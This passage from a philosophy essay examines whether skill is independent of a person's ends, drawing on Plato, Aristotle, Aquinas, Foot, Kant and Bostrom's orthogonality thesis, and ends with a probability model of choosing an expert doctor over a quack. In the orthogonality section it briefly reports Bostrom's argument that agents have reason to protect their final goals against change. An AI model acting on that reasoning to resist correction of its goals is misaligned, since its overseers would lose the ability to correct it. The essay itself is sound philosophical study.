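Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, made Aristotle's remark about willing error part of a general distinction between the ability to do good work and the good use of that ability. In the *Summa Theologiae* he argues that a craft gives a person only the ability (I-II, q. 57, a. 4). Grammar, for example, enables a man to speak correctly but doesn't ensure that he always will (q. 56, a. 3). Prudence, his term for practical wisdom, also gives the good use, because nobody can have it without rightly ordered desires. A craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose therefore deserves more credit, as a craftsman, than one who makes it unwillingly, but a deliberate mistake is more contrary to prudence than an unintended one.

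Philippa Foot, a British philosopher who helped revive interest in the virtues, drew on Aristotle and Aquinas in her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978). She imagines a teacher who misspells a word on the blackboard to illustrate a point. If accused of being unable to spell, he can reply that he did it deliberately. A man accused of acting unjustly or cruelly can't clear himself that way. Foot concludes that a virtue must engage the will and is not a mere capacity.

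Her test works because saying that an error was deliberate answers a charge of inability. Hippias' runner and Socrates' arithmetician can both use this excuse. A judge who has sold a verdict can also use it if someone accuses him of not knowing the law, but it makes things worse if the accusation is corruption. This supports Hippias' protest that people blame deliberate wrongs more severely.

Foot is less strict about courage. Some philosophers deny that a murderer can show courage, since a virtue could not help him to murder. Foot suggests that he may have courage, but that it doesn't operate as a virtue when he uses it for a bad end, just as a poison doesn't act as a poison in every situation. This seems more natural than denying that bold criminals have courage, but it means that a person can use a trait that is normally a virtue to do wrong. Even justice may be open to some misuse. Socrates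 tells Thrasymachus that a gang of thieves will fail if its members treat one another unjustly (351c–d), so a leader who divides the loot fairly helps them to rob more people. Foot could say that his fairness is not operating as a virtue. Aristotle would more likely say that he isn't just, because he wants fair shares only among his friends.

### Whether virtue is a skill after all

Recent philosophers have reopened the question by asking whether virtue is a skill, in a sense close to the Greek *technē*. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) that it isn't. She connects skills mainly with effectiveness in action and virtues with motivation. A generous person may need skills to help people well, such as knowing how to offer money without humiliating them, but someone could have those skills without caring about anyone.

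Julia Annas defends the comparison between virtue and skill in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011). She means skills such as playing the piano, which nobody masters by routine. The learner has to understand what her teacher is doing, learn to do it for herself, and keep trying to do it better. Annas calls these features the need to learn and the drive to aspire, and she finds both in virtue. A child who knows honesty only as a list of forbidden lies has only begun to learn it, and has to work out what honesty requires in situations her parents never mentioned. On this view, wanting to do well is part of acquiring a skill, so motivation doesn't separate skills from virtues as sharply as Zagzebski thinks.

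That still leaves the accomplished pianist who plays badly on purpose. In *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue* (2016), Matt Stichter answers that examples like Foot's make skill and virtue look different because they direct our attention to the performance when the topic is skill and to the person when it is virtue. If we judge the performer instead, deliberate error counts against him too. A tennis player who stops trying in the third set may have shown nothing about his backhand, but his coach will think less of him as a player, because people who care about tennis judge players by their commitment as well as their strokes. Stichter therefore compares a virtuous person with a skilled performer who is also committed to the aims of the practice.

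This is a good reply to anyone who thinks motivation never matters in judging experts. It also helps with the champion runner who loses every race on purpose, since he may be the fastest man in the city and still a poor sportsman. But the reply depends on adding commitment to ability. If "skill" means ability alone, Stichter's virtuous person has more than a skill, and Aristotle and Aquinas could accept most of Stichter's view. If it means ability together with commitment, nobody can have the skill and be indifferent to its aims, but it is then no longer what Socrates attributed to the arithmetician, whose ability is the same whether or not she wishes to give the right answer.

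Being just requires a commitment that being good at tennis does not. A tennis player who loses interest at thirty and spends a year coaching children, without feeling guilty about it, may still beat most of her former rivals on a good day. A judge stops being just as soon as he loses interest in giving fair verdicts, even if he never forgets a statute or precedent.

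## How far the passages show that ability is independent of ends

Knowing arithmetic doesn't make an accountant keep honest books, and knowing medicine doesn't make a doctor want his patients to live. From such cases one might conclude that ability in general has nothing to do with what people want. That conclusion could mean at least three things, each going further than the one before:

- (a) A single craft can serve opposite ends.
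- (b) All of a person's skill in reaching ends, taken together, leaves open what her ends are.
- (c) No knowledge whatever, even of good and bad, fixes a person's ends.

### From one craft to all of them

The cases in both dialogues support (a). The arithmetician can give a wrong total on purpose, the archer can miss on purpose, and the doctor who can cure a disease often knows how to cause one. Some cases fail, such as the watchman who can't pick a lock, but (a) requires only that some crafts work this way. In the successful cases, desire or choice decides which result the person produces.

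Socrates never argues that someone who had mastered every craft would still be free to aim at anything. This doesn't follow even if each craft alone leaves a person free to do so, just as three clues may each leave several suspects but together leave only one. Hippias, who claims an unusual number of crafts, doesn't consider the possibility that mastering them all could remove this freedom.

We still have good reason to accept (b). Several clues can together identify a culprit because each rules out some suspects, but learning a craft doesn't rule out any aim. Someone who knows medicine and then learns navigation can bring about more results, but neither subject has taught her which results to want. A runner who throws a race for a bribe may invest the money skilfully and spend the profit on a well-built ship, but she still needs some reason to want a ship.

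The exception would be a craft of knowing which ends are worth having, like the kingly craft that Socrates looks for in the *Euthydemus*. Claim (b) is plausible only if "skill in reaching ends" excludes this craft. The claim is also compatible with skills influencing what people care about. Ten years of nursing may well make someone care more about the sick, though it won't necessarily do so.

Claim (c) also covers the kingly craft, and the *Hippias Minor* supports it only if justice is the same kind of knowledge as archery. A just person could then act unjustly on purpose, as an archer can deliberately miss the target. But elsewhere Plato treats knowledge of good and bad as immune to misuse, and Aristotle makes justice a state of character, so whether justice is like archery is disputed. More examples of runners and archers can't settle this, because they don't show that justice is like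 those skills.

### Sharp eyes and bad targets

Plato comes closest to (b) in the passage on clever rogues in Book VII of the *Republic* (518d–519b). Socrates denies that teachers can put knowledge into a soul like sight into blind eyes. He says the soul can already see, and education turns it towards the right things. He compares it to an eye that can turn to the light only if the whole body turns with it. The rogue's intelligence does harm because it faces the wrong way. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, sensual pleasures hang on him "like leaden weights" and drag his gaze down. If someone had cut them away in childhood, the same faculty would have seen the truth as keenly as it now sees what he is after.

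Here Socrates is discussing intelligence as a whole, not a single craft. He also thinks the same man could have been good without being any cleverer. Both points favour (b), but neither supports (c). The rogue sees clearly how to get what he wants, but he isn't looking at the good. Socrates doesn't describe anyone who sees the good just as clearly and still steals.

Aristotle also writes of an "eye of the soul" in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, just after defining cleverness (VI.12, 1144a23–28) as the ability to do whatever leads to the target we have set ourselves, and to hit it. If the target is noble, cleverness deserves praise, and if it is bad, Aristotle calls the cleverness ruthless. Unlike medicine and archery, which each have a subject matter, cleverness can serve any target, so Aristotle can reach something very like (b) without generalising from the crafts.

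Two people with opposite targets can be equally clever, but they can't both be practically wise, because practical wisdom also requires a good character. Whether Aristotle also rejects (c) depends on whether practical wisdom counts as knowledge. If it isn't knowledge, as he says in the *Eudemian Ethics*, he could accept (c) and say that character fixes a person's ends.

In the *Rhetoric* (I.1, 1355b), Aristotle considers the complaint that an unjust speaker can do great harm. He replies that one could say this of "all good things except virtue", and above all of the most useful ones, such as strength, health, wealth and generalship. Gorgias had defended rhetoric similarly by comparing it with boxing, but Aristotle exempts virtue, so his principle supports (b) but not (c). He also remarks that a man is a sophist because of his moral purpose, not his ability. Hippias, himself a sophist, could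 have similarly objected to Socrates that "false" describes what a man intends.

The same chapter gives a reason to doubt that ability is wholly independent of ends. Aristotle wants speakers to be able to argue either side of a question, so that they can see the facts and answer unfair opponents. But he thinks that what is true and better is nearly always easier to prove. If he is right, rhetoric can serve either end but usually serves the truth better, because a speaker defending a falsehood has a harder job than an equally skilled speaker defending the truth.

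### Kant's physician and poisoner

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant compares the instructions a physician needs to cure a man with those a poisoner needs to kill him (4:415). He considers them "to this extent of equal worth", because each achieves its aim perfectly. Kant calls such instructions imperatives of skill, which don't depend on whether the end is good. He observes that because parents can't know what their children will want in later life, they have them learn all sorts of skills, but commonly neglect to develop the children's judgement about what is worth wanting. This complaint makes sense only if something like (b) is true, because if enough skill taught children what to want, their parents would have nothing to correct.

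Kant's example involves two sets of instructions, and he doesn't claim that a physician who knows one must know the other. Even if healing and poisoning had nothing in common, a person who wanted to kill could study poisoning and become as skilled as any doctor. The capacity for opposites makes it easy to see that a skill doesn't determine the ends it is used for, but claim (b) could be true even if every craft could produce only one of two opposites, as heat can only warm in Aristotle's example.

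Earlier in the book (4:393–394), Kant argues that only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence, wit and courage can do great harm in someone whose will is bad. So can self-control and calm reflection, although the ancients praised them unconditionally. Kant thinks being cold-blooded makes a villain more dangerous. He comes near to (c) when he explains why people need commands of reason (4:414). A person doesn't always know what is good, and even if he did, he might still act on principles opposed to reason. A divine will would need no commands because it would already want what the moral law requires. Kant thinks reason can move people without help from their inclinations, but it doesn't always prevail, so knowing what is good doesn't guarantee that they will pursue it.

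### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends a claim that sounds much like (b). His orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so you can't infer a point's position on one axis from its position on the other.

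Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is close to Aristotle's cleverness. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Dung points out in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that money usually isn't one, since people want it for what it buys. Bostrom, who is writing about artificial minds, imagines one whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions to the independence of intelligence from goals. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also says that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to produce.

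The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and final goal are possible, whereas Socrates' examples concern what one person can do. That person's final goal may never change. A doctor who cures one patient for a fee and poisons another for an inheritance may have only one final goal, a comfortable old age. A craft could therefore be used to produce opposite results even if everyone had the same final goal.

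The entry *orthogonality thesis* on the website LessWrong argues from what one agent could do for pay to what other possible agents could do. If aliens offered you a fortune to bring about some outcome, an agent who wanted that outcome for its own sake could work out how to do it at least as well as you could. By the same reasoning, if Hippias could give ten false totals for a bribe, there could be a man who knew as much arithmetic as Hippias and loved false totals for their own sake, like the false man in Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. The entry grants that the argument would fail if an agent could want a pointless thing only because some mental defect kept it from noticing that the thing was pointless.

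Socrates could make a different objection, that the clever rogue and the philosopher share a final goal and the rogue is mistaken about what it is. Penner's *Inequality, Intention, and Ignorance* attributes to him the doctrine that people who act intentionally always seek their own greatest available good over the rest of their lives. In the *Republic* itself, not long before the passage on clever rogues, Socrates says that every soul pursues the good and does everything for its sake (505d–e).

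Someone who believes this can accept both (a) and (b). People's nature already determines what they finally want, so their skill doesn't, and the rogue won't learn that money isn't the good by becoming good at making it. But if the doctrine is true of every possible agent, only one final goal is available and the orthogonality thesis is false. The thesis could still hold for other minds if the doctrine is true only of human beings.

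Kant holds a partly similar view. Just after discussing the physician and the poisoner, he says we can assume that every human being aims at happiness by natural necessity, though he thinks people can aim at other things too. He also thinks the idea of happiness is so indefinite that people can't say consistently what they really want. A man who wishes for riches may get envy and worry along with them. If a shared goal is this vague, it excludes very little that anyone might do.

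A man might count sand for its own sake or because he thinks that counting sand is the good. The difference matters once somebody convinces him that sand-counting isn't good, because he has a reason to stop only if he wanted the good. Bostrom argues that agents usually have reason to protect their final goals, since an agent that loses a goal will no longer work towards it. If money is the rogue's final goal, and he suspects that philosophy would make him give the money back, he has reason to avoid philosophers. On the Socratic view he ought to seek them out, because losing a false belief about the good would bring him closer to what he wants.

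Dung says that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain an agent's final goals. He mentions Müller and Cannon, who argue that even human beings can ask whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible, and reconsider them. Bostrom answers that the thesis could be true even if nobody could fully understand moral facts without acting on them, since an agent might be superb at working out means to ends but lack whatever else it takes to understand those facts. Plato's rogue is somewhat like this agent, since he sees clearly how to reach his end while facing away from the good. So the orthogonality thesis doesn't require (c).

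Claim (c) doesn't establish the thesis either. Bostrom compares his position with David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. That view is close to (c), and Bostrom says it would support the thesis, though he doesn't rely on it. But if all agents necessarily had the same basic desire, Hume could be right about beliefs and the thesis would still be false.

Examples of clever people with bad aims don't settle whether ability is independent of ends either. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* suggests from examples that high intelligence has had no strong effect on people's ethics. Socrates could agree and say that these people all wanted the good but disagreed about what it was.

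Bostrom borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit that is harder for Socrates. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but Bostrom needs only the weaker point that the man may plan as intelligently as anyone. If such a man is possible, someone can know what will hurt him and not care, and not everyone seeks his own greatest good. Socrates would presumably doubt that the man really understands that the pain on Tuesday will be his own.

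### Choosing between an expert and a quack

The orthogonality thesis, even if true, wouldn't tell a patient how likely it is that a skilled doctor wishes her harm. Suppose an expert heals 90 per cent of his patients if he means well and 10 per cent if he doesn't, while a quack heals 50 per cent whatever he intends. If *p* is the probability that the expert means well, a patient who goes to him recovers with probability

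0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

The patient's chance of recovery with the expert is greater than 50 per cent only when *p*, the chance that he means well, is greater than 50 per cent. If *p* is 70 per cent, her chance of recovery is 66 per cent and she should choose him. If *p* is 30 per cent, her chance falls to 34 per cent and she should go to the quack.

Socrates ranks people by ability, so he counts the expert as better whatever *p* is, since the expert can bring about either result far more reliably than the quack. Hippias fears someone who has already done wrong knowingly. That history gives people reason to think *p* is low, and if the man certainly means harm, the patient's chance of recovery is 40 percentage points lower with him than with the quack. Both Socrates and Hippias are right, because Socrates is judging what the expert can do and Hippias is judging what he is likely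 to do. They seem to disagree because neither says whether "better" means better at medicine or better for the patient.

More skill doesn't remove Hippias' worry. If the expert improves until he heals 99 per cent when he means well and only 1 per cent when he doesn't, the patient should still choose him only if he is more likely than not to mean well. But a mistake about his intentions now reduces her chance of being healed by more.

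The threshold of one half depends on the figures. If most patients would recover anyway and the quack's pills are harmless, he might heal 80 per cent, and the expert would be the better choice only if *p* were above seven eighths. If instead the ill-disposed expert is so afraid of getting caught that he heals 40 per cent of his patients, she should choose the expert whenever *p* is above one fifth. The laws that Hippias cites could have this effect, since a severe penalty for deliberate harm gives a malicious doctor a reason to cure people, though it cannot give a quack the medical knowledge he lacks.

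The malicious expert also has one advantage over the quack. If his aims changed, he would immediately start healing 90 per cent of his patients, while a well-meaning quack would still need years of study. Socrates takes a similar view of the clever rogues in the *Republic*, whose sharp sight would have served them just as well if their upbringing had turned them toward good ends.

A patient has to judge a doctor's skill and good will separately. If justice is a kind of knowledge that nobody can misuse, the expert in justice is always the better choice. Hippias would have no reason to fear such a person, but he would still have to recognise one, and a clever fraud might be very good at seeming just.
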